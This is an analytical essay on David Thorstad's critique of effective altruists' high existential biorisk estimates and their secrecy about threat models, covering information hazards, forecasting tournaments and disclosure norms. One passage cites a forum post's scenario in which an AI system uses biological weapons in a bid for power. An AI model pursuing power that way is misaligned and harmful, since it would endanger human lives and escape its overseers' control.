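# Thorstad's critique of secrecy about biological risk estimates

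## What are the risk estimates, and what is an information hazard?

Biorisk is the risk from natural, accidental or deliberate biological events. Existential biorisk is the risk that such an event will drive humanity extinct or permanently and drastically destroy its potential. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that prominent members of the effective altruism movement overestimate existential biorisk. He also argues that outsiders cannot check part of the case for high estimates because, he reports, people who claim to know the details call them an information hazard and decline to share them. Those who favour secrecy answer that a public account of how a pathogen could end humanity might help someone who wanted to cause such a catastrophe.

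Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways to do good, is a major funder of work on catastrophic biological risk. Its members' estimates of that risk therefore influence how a good deal of money is spent. The biosecurity programme at Open Philanthropy, a funder close to the movement, had given out hundreds of millions of dollars by 2025.

Thorstad is a critic of effective altruism with close ties to it. In *Blog update*, Thorstad (2023) wrote that he was a research fellow at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford and would soon be an assistant professor at Vanderbilt University. He said he liked many things about effective altruism and had started a blog about the things he did not like. When he appeared on *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, a 2025 episode of the podcast Bio(un)ethical, he had taken up the Vanderbilt post and was still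 an affiliate of the Oxford institute.

"Exaggerating the risks" is a core series on Thorstad's blog, now called Reflective Altruism. According to *Blog update* (Thorstad, 2024), the series opens with an introduction, four posts on climate change and three on a report about power-seeking AI. Parts 9 to 17, which began in July 2023, deal with biorisk. Parts 9 to 11 collect reasons for doubt, Parts 12 to 14 examine particular authors who have estimated or argued for the risk, Parts 15 and 16 turn to language models, and Part 17 draws lessons. Thorstad (2023) explains in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* that he had a hard time getting effective altruists to tell him directly what the threat was, so he started with the sceptics' reasons and only then asked whether the published arguments overcame them.

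### Existential and catastrophic risk

A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity today would kill about 800 million people. That would be a global catastrophe, but probably not an existential one, which would have to kill everyone or leave survivors who never recover what humanity lost. *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, a profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, says that the Black Death killed about 10% of the world's population and that past societies have recovered from pandemics that killed as many as half their people.

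Writers do not always distinguish global catastrophic risks from existential risks. "Global catastrophic biological risk" usually means the risk of a biological event that causes very large worldwide harm, whether or not it is existential. But 80,000 Hours notes in a comparison of definitions that Open Philanthropy has used "global catastrophic risks" for those that could permanently worsen humanity's future or end it, while Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković required only serious damage to human well-being on a global scale.

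The distinction matters because evidence that a very bad pandemic could happen may do little to show that an existential one could. Thorstad points to a thousand-page report that the US government commissioned in 2014 on gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new or stronger properties. The largest death toll it modelled was 80 million, about 1% of humanity, and it did not mention existential risk.

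### The estimates

The highest prominent estimate comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, author of *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 from natural ones, which makes the engineered risk more than 300 times the natural one.

Ord's estimate of the risk from natural pandemics starts with the fossil record. Humanity and similar species have survived too long for a natural extinction risk above 0.1% per century to fit the evidence. Modern life may have raised the risk from disease, because people live closer together and travel more, or lowered it through vaccines and public health services. If the fossil record puts the earlier risk from disease below 1 in 2,000 per century, that risk would have to have grown at least twentyfold to reach 1%, which Ord thinks unlikely. He thinks most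 of the remaining risk comes from the chance that a pandemic causes civilisation to collapse everywhere and the survivors fail to rebuild it.

Thorstad objects that this sets an upper limit on the risk without giving a positive reason for 1 in 10,000. He writes that nobody believes 10,000 re-runs of COVID-19 would include an existential catastrophe. Steven Byrnes, commenting under a copy of the post, replied that one should imagine 10,000 natural pandemics of all kinds, some far deadlier than COVID-19. That is the better thought experiment, but it does not justify the estimate, because Byrnes did not claim to know how many of the 10,000 would kill most of the people they infected, or what would follow if they did.

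The fossil record cannot bound the risk from engineered pandemics, so Ord relies on laboratory escapes, gain-of-function work with bird flu, the Soviet weapons programme with its 9,000 scientists, and the spread of cheap biotechnology to a growing pool of people, a few of whom may be malicious. Thorstad accepts most of these facts but finds no argument that they support an estimate as high as 1 in 30. Vasco Grilo, who reposted the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, also called the inference "very ad hoc and opaque". Byrnes replied that the estimate covers most of a century, and that the record of amateur biology in 2023 cannot show what amateurs will be able to do in 2085. This is a fair reason not to rely too heavily on past failures. But Grilo pointed out that defences will improve as well, and uncertainty about 2085 does not by itself favour 1 in 30 over 1 in 3,000.

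Thorstad gives no estimate of his own in that post. He calls the 1.0–3.3% range that he attributes to leading effective altruists "a bit too high", but he also stresses that probabilities of this kind can be one in ten billion or far smaller. A reader could therefore conclude either that he thinks the range is slightly too high or that he thinks it is far too high.

Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie published several much lower estimates in 2017. Thorstad reports that many of these are orders of magnitude below the range he attributes to leading effective altruists, but he finds little credible support even for these lower figures.

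Snyder-Beattie has since given a much higher figure. In August 2025, when he was running Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme, he told Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that the chance of a catastrophe that would "actually threaten human survival" was 1% to 3%. The question concerned "our lifetimes", according to the 80,000 Hours transcript. This figure was a personal judgement given in conversation. It does not necessarily retract the 2017 paper's calculations, since a person can publish a model without adopting its output as their own estimate.

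It is also not entirely clear what event the 1% to 3% describes. Wiblin restated it as the chance that everyone dies, and Snyder-Beattie agreed. But *How I think about catastrophic biological risk, part I*, a later forum post that builds on the same defensive plan, considers biological threats unlikely to kill everyone directly. It attributes most of the existential risk to indirect routes, such as a die-off too large for industrial civilisation to recover from, or an AI system that uses biological weapons in a bid for power. It also puts the chance of extinction from natural disease below 1 in 1 million, which does not contradict Ord's 1 in 10,000 because Ord's figure includes permanent collapse.

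The closest thing to a systematic survey is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of short-term predictions) estimated the chances of extreme events. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, found that superforecasters generally gave lower estimates of biological risks than specialists did. The exception was catastrophe from natural pathogens, for which the median estimate was 1% among superforecasters and 0.85% among specialists.

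| Source | Date | Event and period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics, next 100 years (Thorstad writes "by 2100") | 1 in 30 (3.3%) |
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from natural pandemics, same period | 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) |
| Leading effective altruists, as Thorstad reports | 2023 | Existential catastrophe from biological causes, by 2100 | 1.0–3.3% |
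| Millett and Snyder-Beattie | 2017 | Existential biorisk, several calculations | Many results orders of magnitude below 1.0–3.3% |
| Tournament medians, from 80,000 Hours | 2022 | Biological event that kills at least 10% of humanity, by 2100 | About 1–3% |
| Tournament medians, from 80,000 Hours | 2022 | Human extinction from a biological event, by 2100 | 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100 |
| Snyder-Beattie, to Wiblin | 2025 | Catastrophe that threatens human survival, "our lifetimes" | 1–3% |
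| Researchers cited by 80,000 Hours | 2026 profile | Human extinction from a biological catastrophe, next 100 years | Above 1 in 10,000, potentially 1 in 100 |

The tournament's medians for extinction differ by a factor of 500. Ord's 1 in 30 is only about three times the top of that range, though it covers a wider class of outcomes. 80,000 Hours considers the tournament figures perhaps the best available but warns against relying on them heavily. There is little evidence that anyone can forecast accurately over decades, and the organisers drew their specialists from people who already worked on catastrophic risks. According to the tournament report, as quoted by Grilo, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The specialists' 1% is therefore a weak independent check on what effective altruists believe.

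A commenter who writes as JWS objected to Thorstad's own use of the tournament as well, saying he had cited the fall in the superforecasters' estimate from 0.1% to 0.01% during it but left out the rise in the specialists' estimate from 0.7% to 1%.

None of this is strong public evidence for any particular number. 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks* describes all the main sources of evidence as equivocal. Some experts are alarmed and others sceptical, and no past outbreak has come close to causing human extinction. Much therefore depends on what new biotechnology might allow, and authors withhold some of their evidence about that. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk, part I* argues that one breakthrough can overturn assumptions about how dangerous a pathogen is or how well medicine can counter it, and mentions "numerous examples of such assumptions being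 broken that I won't describe publicly".

### Information hazards

Bostrom (2011) gave the standard definition of an information hazard in *Information Hazards*. It is a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause harm. The definition excludes false information, although that can also do damage. Someone who withholds information about a threat as an information hazard therefore implies that it contains something true and useful to an attacker, which is close to what a sceptic wants to see shown.

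Calling a piece of information an information hazard does not establish that it should be kept secret. Bostrom thought that in many cases the best response is to carry on as though the hazard did not exist. He did not try to work out how common or serious such hazards are, or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge.

His typology is long, but three of its categories do most of the work in biosecurity:

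- A **data hazard** lies in specific data. Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon.
- An **idea hazard** lies in a general idea, even without the details. For a well-prepared developer, the thought of building a bomb from a fission reaction might have been guidance enough, and the mere demonstration that something is possible can encourage others to repeat it.
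- An **attention hazard** lies in pointing people towards something that is already public. An attacker has countless possible methods and must search among them, so experts who single out the most potent ones shorten the search.

How much a critic can reasonably ask to see depends on the type of hazard. If only the data are dangerous, an expert can leave out sequences and protocols and still give a threat model: who could cause the harm, by what steps, and what stands in the way. If the idea itself is dangerous, the threat model may have to stay private too. Concern about attention hazards could limit disclosure the most, since an expert might decline even to say which published paper is worrying. It also makes publishing high risk estimates a little awkward, because saying publicly that engineered pandemics are among the most likely ways for humanity to end already draws general attention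 to biology.

Bostrom also saw drawbacks to concealing information. Clumsy attempts to suppress something can draw attention to it. The British government's attempt to ban *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoir, helped make a rather dull book a bestseller. He also noted that secrecy policies have often served special interests, and cited Arthur Kantrowitz's argument that access to secrets gives insiders status and power. Bostrom wrote that outsiders often have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on protection from scrutiny.

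### The unilateralist's curse

A careful expert might still think it safe to explain a particular threat to a particular critic. The usual reason for not leaving the choice to that expert is the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described in a 2016 paper. When several people each decide alone whether to release a piece of information, it gets out even if only the least cautious of them chooses to release it.

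Suppose 20 researchers know a detail that would do more harm than good if published. Each weighs the decision carefully and in good faith, but has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that publication is worthwhile. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − 0.05)^20, or about 64%. With 50 researchers, it is about 92%. One mistaken judgement is enough to make the detail public, and the other researchers cannot take it back.

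This is the main argument for infohazard norms, the biosecurity community's shared rules about which threat details not to develop, discuss or publish. Under such a norm, researchers defer to the group even when their own judgement favours speaking, so their refusal to explain a threat may not reflect their own view of how dangerous the explanation would be.

The chance that at least one person errs grows more slowly with group size when people share the same evidence and tend to make the same mistakes, because each extra decision-maker adds less independent chance of error. Requiring everyone's consent to publish creates the opposite problem, since the most cautious member then decides for the group. If 20 people each had the same 5% error rate and erred independently, they would block a harmless and useful disclosure about 64% of the time.

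## What does Thorstad argue, and does the argument work?

Thorstad ran into these norms as an outsider. In Part 9 of his series, published in July 2023, he admits that he struggled to write about biorisk because nobody would tell him exactly what the risk was supposed to be. When he asked high-ranking effective altruists, including some who worked in biosecurity, they said the details were an information hazard. They also rejected his suggestion that a government health agency or the CIA assess the threat independently. One of them told him that they understood why he could not believe them without detailed arguments, and that they could live with that.

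Thorstad is reporting private conversations with people he does not name, so readers cannot ask them for their version. He also told the story a little differently in *David Thorstad*, the 2025 episode of Bio(un)ethical, when Pierson and Gibert asked him about effective altruism's record of predictions. He said he had asked a very high-ranking effective altruist why they did not tell the CIA, and had "gotten no response". He may have been describing a different conversation, but getting no response is weaker evidence than getting a refusal.

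Other people in the movement describe the same secrecy. In a comment on *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?*, a forum post by a researcher with Open Philanthropy funding, a community organiser wrote that neither they nor their group members had access to the threat models that biosecurity people actually worry about. The organiser also criticised Thorstad's Part 9 as "somewhat disappointing epistemically". Crawford, Adamson and Ladish complained on the Effective Altruism Forum that saying "Info hazard!" ends discussion by fiat. So there is good evidence that insiders withhold threat models from outsiders, but Thorstad is the only source for the refusal of independent review.

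He does not set out his argument formally, but it seems to run like this:

1. A claim that existential biorisk is as high as a few per cent this century needs strong evidence.
2. The published arguments do not supply it.
3. People who hold high estimates say that they have more evidence, but they will not share it with critics.
4. They have also declined to put it before an independent reviewer.
5. Critics therefore cannot tell whether the withheld evidence is any good.
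6. So outsiders lack good reason to accept the high estimates.

If the steps hold, outsiders need not believe the estimates. This does not show that the estimates are too high, because a claim can be true even if its supporters refuse to defend it. For that, Thorstad needs the separate reasons for doubt that he collects in Parts 9 to 11. The argument also does not show that the biosecurity community should change its norms. Secrecy has the drawback of leaving outsiders unconvinced, but anyone who wants different norms has to weigh that against the harm that disclosure might do.

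### Ord's case for 1 in 30

Thorstad illustrates the second step most fully in Part 13, which examines Ord's chapter in *The Precipice*. Thorstad searches the chapter for anything that would justify moving from familiar facts about biology to a 1 in 30 chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics.

On laboratory accidents, Ord argues that even BSL-4 laboratories, which have the highest level of containment, are not safe enough for work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic as bad as the 1918 flu or worse. Thorstad replies that no one thinks a pandemic like the 1918 flu has a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Ord's argument therefore depends on the words "or worse", and he does not say how much worse or why.

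Ord also suggests, in one sentence, that superpowers or rogue states could seek deterrence by creating a pathogen that threatens all of humanity. Thorstad thinks this claim needs a substantial argument that such a pathogen is feasible this century, and another that a state would want one when nuclear weapons already deter enemies and are far easier to aim.

Biological weapons have caused few deaths so far, but Ord warns that these deaths may follow a power law, in which rare, enormous events account for much of the harm. The low death toll so far would then be less reassuring than it looks. Thorstad accepts this point but adds that the published power-law estimate most favourable to Ord is still orders of magnitude below 1 in 30.

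Thorstad also disputes Ord's evidence about motive. Ord's best example of people who wanted to destroy humanity is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 22 people in attacks with nerve agents. Thorstad says the research record makes clear that the cult had no such aim. Even if it had, that would not show that biotechnology will soon supply the means. Ord asks what will happen when the number of people able to create a global pandemic grows large enough to include such a group, and Thorstad answers that "questions are not arguments".

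Most of this criticism seems right. Ord describes real dangers and then gives a number, with no calculation that connects them.

Thorstad's argument is weaker on the Soviet weapons programme. He complains that Ord reports its scientists, stockpiles and accidents but leaves out how far it fell short. A bioweapons expert he quotes concluded that in 20 years the programme never produced a weapon that would change the outcome of a war, or even a battle. Larks, who commented on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the post, replied that the most dangerous parts of the programme would presumably also have been the most secret. The expert had also cautioned that "we don't fully know what the programme was". The Soviet record is therefore only weak evidence that such weapons are hard to make. But a possible success that nobody outside the programme knows about cannot support Ord's estimate either.

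Thorstad also examined only part of the public case for high estimates, namely one chapter and, in Part 12, Millett and Snyder-Beattie's paper. Jeff Kaufman, who works on biosecurity, replied under Part 13 that he had recently argued for worrying about individual attackers in *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks*. That post recommends *Delay, Detect, Defend*, a paper by Kevin Esvelt. Thorstad ends Part 13 by saying that readers will have to look elsewhere for arguments in favour of high estimates. His second step is best read as a claim about the arguments he examined.

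### What a refusal tells an outsider

If authors withhold their best evidence, we should expect their published case to be thin whether or not the full case is good. Whether Thorstad's argument works therefore depends largely on how outsiders should respond when someone says they have more evidence but cannot share it.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. An outsider starts out 1% confident that somebody holds a sound secret threat model for an existential pandemic. If such a model exists, the outsider thinks there is a 90% chance that insiders will refuse to explain it. If none exists, there is still a 60% chance of a refusal, because people may sincerely overrate what they know or may simply be following the norm. After a refusal, the outsider's confidence should be

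(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.6) ≈ 1.5%.

The refusal raises the outsider's confidence in the secret model only slightly. Suppose the insiders show their evidence to a reviewer whom the outsider trusts. The reviewer would endorse a sound model 80% of the time and an unsound one 10% of the time. An endorsement would raise the outsider's confidence from 1.5% to about 11%, even though the outsider has not seen the details.

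The table repeats the sum for less sceptical starting points.

| Confidence at the start | After a refusal | After a refusal, then an endorsement | After a refusal, then no endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 11% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 7% | 39% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 27% | 75% | 8% |

The numbers show why the fourth step matters so much to Thorstad's complaint. A refusal to tell a blogger is very weak evidence, and it gets weaker as the norm of secrecy gets stricter. If everyone in biosecurity always refused, whatever they knew, an outsider would learn nothing from a refusal. For the same reason, a critic should not treat a refusal as a sign that insiders are bluffing.

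Declining independent review is a bit different, because someone with a sound case has more to gain from review than someone without one. If holders of a sound model would decline review 70% of the time and everyone else 90% of the time, the outsider who had reached 1.5% should lower that estimate to about 1.2%. This change is also small, and an insider might have good reasons not to brief an intelligence agency on new ways to cause a catastrophe.

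The illustration leaves out the insiders' testimony, which may matter more than the refusal. When a careful person says they have seen the evidence and find it convincing, that is itself evidence, and people often accept expert testimony they cannot check. How much it should count here depends on how many insiders have assessed the threat for themselves, because a hundred people who all defer to the same five provide closer to five independent opinions than a hundred. Outsiders have some reason to think the number is small. According to *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?*, junior members of the community defer to senior ones without fully understanding their reasoning, and even senior people have little time to explain it. The researcher who wrote the post said they had started working on protective equipment "by deference".

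The insiders can still be reasonable, because two people with different evidence can properly hold different probabilities. The person who told Thorstad that they could live with his disbelief seems to have accepted this. The position is harder to maintain when insiders ask outsiders for money or a policy change, because they then need outsiders to act on a belief they have been given little reason to hold.

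Thorstad's argument shows that claims about secret evidence give an outsider little reason to raise their estimate of the risk. But it doesn't establish what their initial estimate should be, so someone who already thought the risk was 3% can accept every step about secrecy and stay at 3%.

### Are the estimates too high?

In Part 13, Thorstad repeats the maxim that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". When Pierson and Gibert asked him what makes a claim extraordinary, he said that he just meant implausible, and that when someone asks him why a claim is implausible, "we're mostly back to priors". The maxim therefore cannot settle a dispute with people who find the claim plausible. The argument depends on the reasons for starting with a low prior.

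Thorstad gives good reasons to think that only a very unusual pandemic could end humanity. The fossil record contains one confirmed case of disease driving a mammal to extinction, a species of rat on Christmas Island. Past societies recovered from terrible plagues, and modern societies can respond in ways that rats and medieval cities could not. Simple public health measures in Wuhan and Hubei may have cut COVID-19 cases by a factor of 67 by the end of February 2020, and vaccines followed. Humans are also numerous and widely spread, and some are isolated on submarines.

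He also told Pierson and Gibert that effective altruists had examined asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change and nuclear war, found little existential risk in any of them, and then placed most of the remaining risk where there is least evidence. If one already knew that the total risk was high, ruling out the familiar causes would make the obscure ones more likely. Without that knowledge, Thorstad says, each cause ruled out should lower the estimate of the total. This reasoning is correct but limited, because the rarity of asteroid impacts is not evidence about what a designed pathogen could do. The earlier findings are evidence about biological risk only if they show that the same people, using similar methods, tend to overestimate risks.

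#### What experts think

Thorstad relies heavily on expert opinion. He writes that most experts are deeply sceptical of Ord's claim, and his evidence includes a study by Catherine Jefferson and colleagues. They describe two ideas as myths: that synthetic biology could be used to design radically new pathogens, and that terrorists want biological weapons for mass-casualty attacks. They expect an actual attack to be crude and to kill far fewer people than popular scenarios suggest.

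A commenter called ClimateDoc checked Part 10 and found that Thorstad's evidence for his claim about "most experts" consisted of two papers, with seven authors in total, and a panel of four experts convened by one of those authors. Thorstad wrote that he took the claim to be uncontroversial, and asked another commenter, Peeter Laas, to back him up. Laas has a doctorate in gene technology and had spent 13 years on a biology advisory board in an EU member state. He had already written that he could not see the risk getting close to 1% by 2100 unless countermeasures research itself spread dangerous agents. JWS, who described themselves as generally a big fan of Thorstad's work, then objected that the evidence did not match his confidence, and asked what the numerator and denominator were. Laas's view does not answer that question, because he is only one informed sceptic.

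Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* offers more recent support. Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience and reported that bioweapons are difficult to make. But these experts, like Jefferson's group, were mainly discussing how hard an attack is now or in the near future. Someone can agree with all of it and still think there is a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100.

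The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked about extinction directly, and its results do not fit Thorstad's picture of the experts very well. As JWS pointed out, the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction from engineered pathogens fell to 0.01% during the tournament, but the biorisk experts' median rose to 1%. Williams confirms the direction of both changes and says they also hold among people who answered both the first and last surveys.

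However, the experts' figure doesn't deserve much weight. Fourteen biorisk experts took the first survey, eight of them graduate students, and only seven took the last. Many of the tournament's experts also had some contact with effective altruism, and Williams says the biorisk group is unlikely to be representative of the field.

Their answers are also hard to reconcile. The experts' median forecast was zero biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050, whether by states or non-state actors. The superforecasters, who thought extinction was a hundred times less likely, expected slightly more such attacks. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates to particular routes to extinction, or that the experts had in mind routes the questions did not cover. The extinction question also covered a longer period, which may explain some of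 the gap.

There is no record of the experts' reasoning, because the organisers kept the extinction questions about pathogens out of the main tournament. They worried that discussion and written rationales might create information hazards, so participants only gave an estimate before the tournament and another after it. The tournament was meant to test whether people who disagreed could persuade each other with arguments, but participants exchanged no arguments on this question. The fall in the superforecasters' median is therefore not evidence that they had heard the case for high risk and rejected it.

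There is also little reason to trust one group over the other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reported that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved. People who did well on short-term questions did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-term risk than others.

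Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that long-range forecasts of this kind are mostly noise, and that averaging them exaggerates small risks because an estimate can be far too high but cannot fall below zero. His warning about averaging is fair for means, but the tournament's headline figures are medians, which a few extreme answers barely change. And if the forecasts are mostly noise, he cannot use the superforecasters' 0.01% as evidence for scepticism.

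#### Future technology and the missing number

Byrnes's objection, that we can learn little about 2085 from the biology of 2023, applies to most of this evidence. He made the same point about the Soviet programme, which used the science of its day. Grilo answered that past data can still help. For example, one could check whether laboratory accidents have increased as the cost of sequencing DNA has fallen, and extrapolate from that.

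The tournament shows that forecasts about technology can be badly wrong in either direction. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so, and experts gave it 8.6%. Both groups greatly overestimated progress on capturing carbon dioxide from the air. The superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was 32 times the real figure, and the experts' was 60 times. Byrnes is right that a reassuring past is a poor guide to a fast-moving technology, but the carbon capture forecasts show that technologies people expect to move fast sometimes do not.

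A commenter called calebp, who was sympathetic to Thorstad's overall view, wanted him to state a prior, say which evidence should shift it, and give a final estimate. Joshua Blake replied that Thorstad had more or less done this by giving reasons for doubt and then asking whether Ord overcame them. Calebp reread the post and agreed that it was more reasonable than he had first thought. His request was still a good one, because readers who are told that Ord's figure is too high need to know what Thorstad is comparing it with.

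The closest thing to an answer comes from the podcast, where Pierson and Gibert recalled that Thorstad, when pressed elsewhere, had put total existential risk a couple of orders of magnitude below Ord's 1 in 6, or around 1 in 600. The same reduction would lower the 1 in 30 estimate for engineered pandemics to roughly 1 in 3,000. Thorstad has not said that he would apply it there, and doing so would fit poorly with his remark that estimates of 1.0–3.3% are "a bit too high".

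Thorstad's reasons for doubt do make the 1 in 30 estimate look poorly supported, and they probably justify starting well below it. But they don't establish whether to start at 1 in 300 or 1 in 30,000, and they are least informative about what new biotechnology might make possible, which is what worried insiders claim to know.

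## Why keep threat details secret, and does that answer Thorstad?

The people who refused Thorstad were following a norm that has serious arguments behind it. *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* (Bakerlee and Alexanian, 2024) explains the norm to newcomers. Chris Bakerlee worked on biosecurity at Open Philanthropy, and Tessa Alexanian has run many of the field's introductory sessions. They advise reading groups to stick to well-known historical examples and not to brainstorm new ways of causing harm with biology. They call the guidance a work in progress and expect some experienced colleagues to disagree with it.

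### Why publishing a threat can backfire

Their most striking example is a 1999 email in which Ayman al-Zawahiri of al-Qaeda told a colleague that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies were "repeatedly expressing concerns that they can be produced simply". *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives an older case. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan inferred that those powers considered the weapons useful, and started its own programme.

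These are good examples of an attention hazard, but al-Zawahiri was responding to general warnings, so his email is as much a reason not to publicise high risk estimates as it is a reason not to share threat models. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) reports that al-Qaeda worked from published journal articles and set up a rudimentary laboratory, but never managed the large-scale release it had planned. Thorstad could fairly cite this as evidence that motive and open literature are not enough for such a release.

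Publishing details of a biological weakness may help attackers more than defenders, because the human immune system can't be updated like software. A vaccine may take years, and protecting people in the meantime could be enormously expensive. Secrecy about weaknesses looks strange to people who know computer security, where someone who finds a flaw usually tells the company responsible, waits perhaps 90 days, and then publishes the details. The company sends out a fix, users install it, and other programmers learn to avoid the mistake.

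Some weaknesses are easier to fix. When journalists showed in 2006 that they could order fragments of a viral genome from commercial suppliers, they exposed a gap in screening that the suppliers could close. Bakerlee and Alexanian think this disclosure probably did more good than harm.

They also argue that defenders rarely need to know about a specific threat. Cleaner indoor air, good protective equipment and vaccine platforms that manufacturers can adapt quickly would help against a wide range of pathogens, so learning about another one may not change what defenders should build.

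A dangerous idea may get out despite secrecy, but delaying it can still be worthwhile. Darwin arrived at natural selection about 20 years before Wallace did, although Thomas Henry Huxley thought the idea obvious once he had heard it. Lewis and colleagues point out that a few sophisticated attackers will probably rediscover an easy idea, whereas many unsophisticated ones might never think of it. Secrecy may therefore help most against people who could kill a great many others but would struggle to threaten humanity as a whole.

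### What would early disclosure cost?

Bakerlee and Alexanian try to quantify the harm of disclosure with an example they admit is contrived. They suppose that a new weapon design represents 5% of catastrophic biorisk over the next 30 years. If nobody reveals it, others will rediscover it and discuss it widely in ten years, leaving attackers 20 years to use it. Revealing it today would give them 30 years, or 50% more. If risk grows in proportion to exposure, they say, disclosure could add 2.5 percentage points to the 30-year risk of a global biological catastrophe.

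That figure is right only if 5% is an absolute probability, so that the design has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within the period. Their wording makes it a share of the total risk. If the total is R, the design contributes 0.05 × R, and the extra ten years add half as much again:

0.5 × 0.05 × R = 0.025 × R

R would have to be 100% for this formula to give 2.5 percentage points. The table shows the results for lower values of R. Its last column assumes that a catastrophe kills 80 million people, the largest toll in the US report on gain-of-function research, and that there is no risk of human extinction.

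| Total 30-year risk (R) | Added by early disclosure | Expected deaths at 80 million per catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.25 percentage points | 200,000 |
| 1% | 0.025 percentage points | 20,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.0025 percentage points | 2,000 |

The harm from disclosure thus depends on how large the risk is, which is a large part of what Thorstad disputes. Someone who thinks R is 10% will expect a hundred times as much harm from the same disclosure as someone who thinks it is 0.1%. If the first person decides what counts as an information hazard, their high estimate becomes a reason to withhold the evidence a critic would need to challenge it. This is a problem for outsiders even if everyone acts in good faith.

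The last column, however, supports secrecy. Even at 0.1%, with no existential risk, revealing the design causes 2,000 deaths in expectation. Someone who agreed with Thorstad about extinction could therefore still refuse to tell him the design.

The example counts only the harm from disclosure, but ten years' warning might also help defenders. If it let them keep the yearly risk a third lower than it would have been after the later discovery, the total risk would be the same either way, since 30 × 2/3 = 20. This holds whatever the size of R. Whether publication makes people safer depends mainly on how well they can counter the threat, which is why it matters so much that biology is hard to patch. The size of R does matter when weighing the danger against other drawbacks of secrecy, such as funders spending money on a threat they have overestimated.

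### Does anyone need the details?

Alexanian addressed a complaint close to Thorstad's in the comments on *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?*, where a community organiser had asked how to make the case for biosecurity without access to the threat models. Alexanian replied that working out whether a particular threat is existential or only catastrophic is not worth the hazards it might create. The distinction matters to some effective altruists choosing careers, but very few people outside the movement think a risk is unimportant because it would leave survivors.

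This is a good answer to someone who doubts that biosecurity deserves attention, but it also supports much of Thorstad's critique. Alexanian also wrote that it is "fairly difficult" to argue that biological hazards are existential rather than catastrophic, and that a threat model detailed enough to convince a hard-headed sceptic would probably be too hazardous to share. If so, outsiders may never see a good argument for a figure like 1 in 30.

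Bakerlee and Alexanian also say that they could set their own priorities based mostly on historical weapons programmes and gain-of-function research. They would bet that such decisions rarely depend on how a speculative future threat would work. This seems plausible for someone deciding whether to work on pandemics at all, but it is harder to reconcile with the claim that secret details justify a high existential estimate. If the historical record is enough, insiders can make their case in public, and Thorstad can reply that Ord's attempt to do so fell well short of supporting 1 in 30. Otherwise, the details do matter to priorities.

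The case for biosecurity can avoid this problem by resting on catastrophic risk and on how few people work on its worst forms. But a funder who cares mainly about humanity's long-run survival still has to compare biology with AI, and according to the governance post, this comparison is difficult without concrete threat models.

The guidance includes the objection that its norms are terrible for knowledge. Bakerlee and Alexanian answer, "Agreed, it's awful." They accept that caution limits coordination and original thinking and makes it harder for newcomers to work out what is going on, but they think caution is usually worth these drawbacks.

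### Criticism from inside the field

Some people who take the hazards seriously think secrecy does too much harm. *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?* complains that even senior people disagree about what counts as hazardous. It also quotes one of the author's colleagues, who said that junior people fixate on a small "gospel" of approved interventions, such as protective equipment and ultraviolet light. A professor sympathetic to longtermism could not understand how effective altruists expected to solve a problem whose nature they could not discuss.

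This becomes a practical difficulty with respirators. The post estimates that stockpiling powered respirators for 80 million people, or 1% of the world's population, would cost $40 billion, assuming $500 each and ignoring storage. They last about five years, so replacing them would cost about $8 billion a year. To justify that, advocates need to show that a pandemic could do irreversible damage and that ordinary equipment would not be good enough, which is hard to do without discussing the threats.

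One commenter recommended using the least hazardous argument that will support a policy. The commenter thought that natural pandemics justify stockpiles of basic equipment, and that the risk of laboratory accidents probably justifies developing better respirators. This approach seems right for modest programmes, but a government can't use it to decide whether to spend $40 billion, because that decision depends on how likely the worst cases are.

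The post also quotes a mentor who said that advocates who cannot disclose their reasoning make other experts suspicious, and that this was "already leading to a backlash". Thorstad repeated the claim in his series. A reader who found the post through the series asked for examples. Alexanian offered several links, including one to Thorstad's series, but described them as suspicion or criticism, not a backlash. The reader pointed out that one of the articles, by the biosecurity scholar Filippa Lentzos, seemed to be about how unlikely the risks are in the near term. So outside experts do criticise effective altruists' work on biosecurity, but there is little evidence that secrecy is the main cause.

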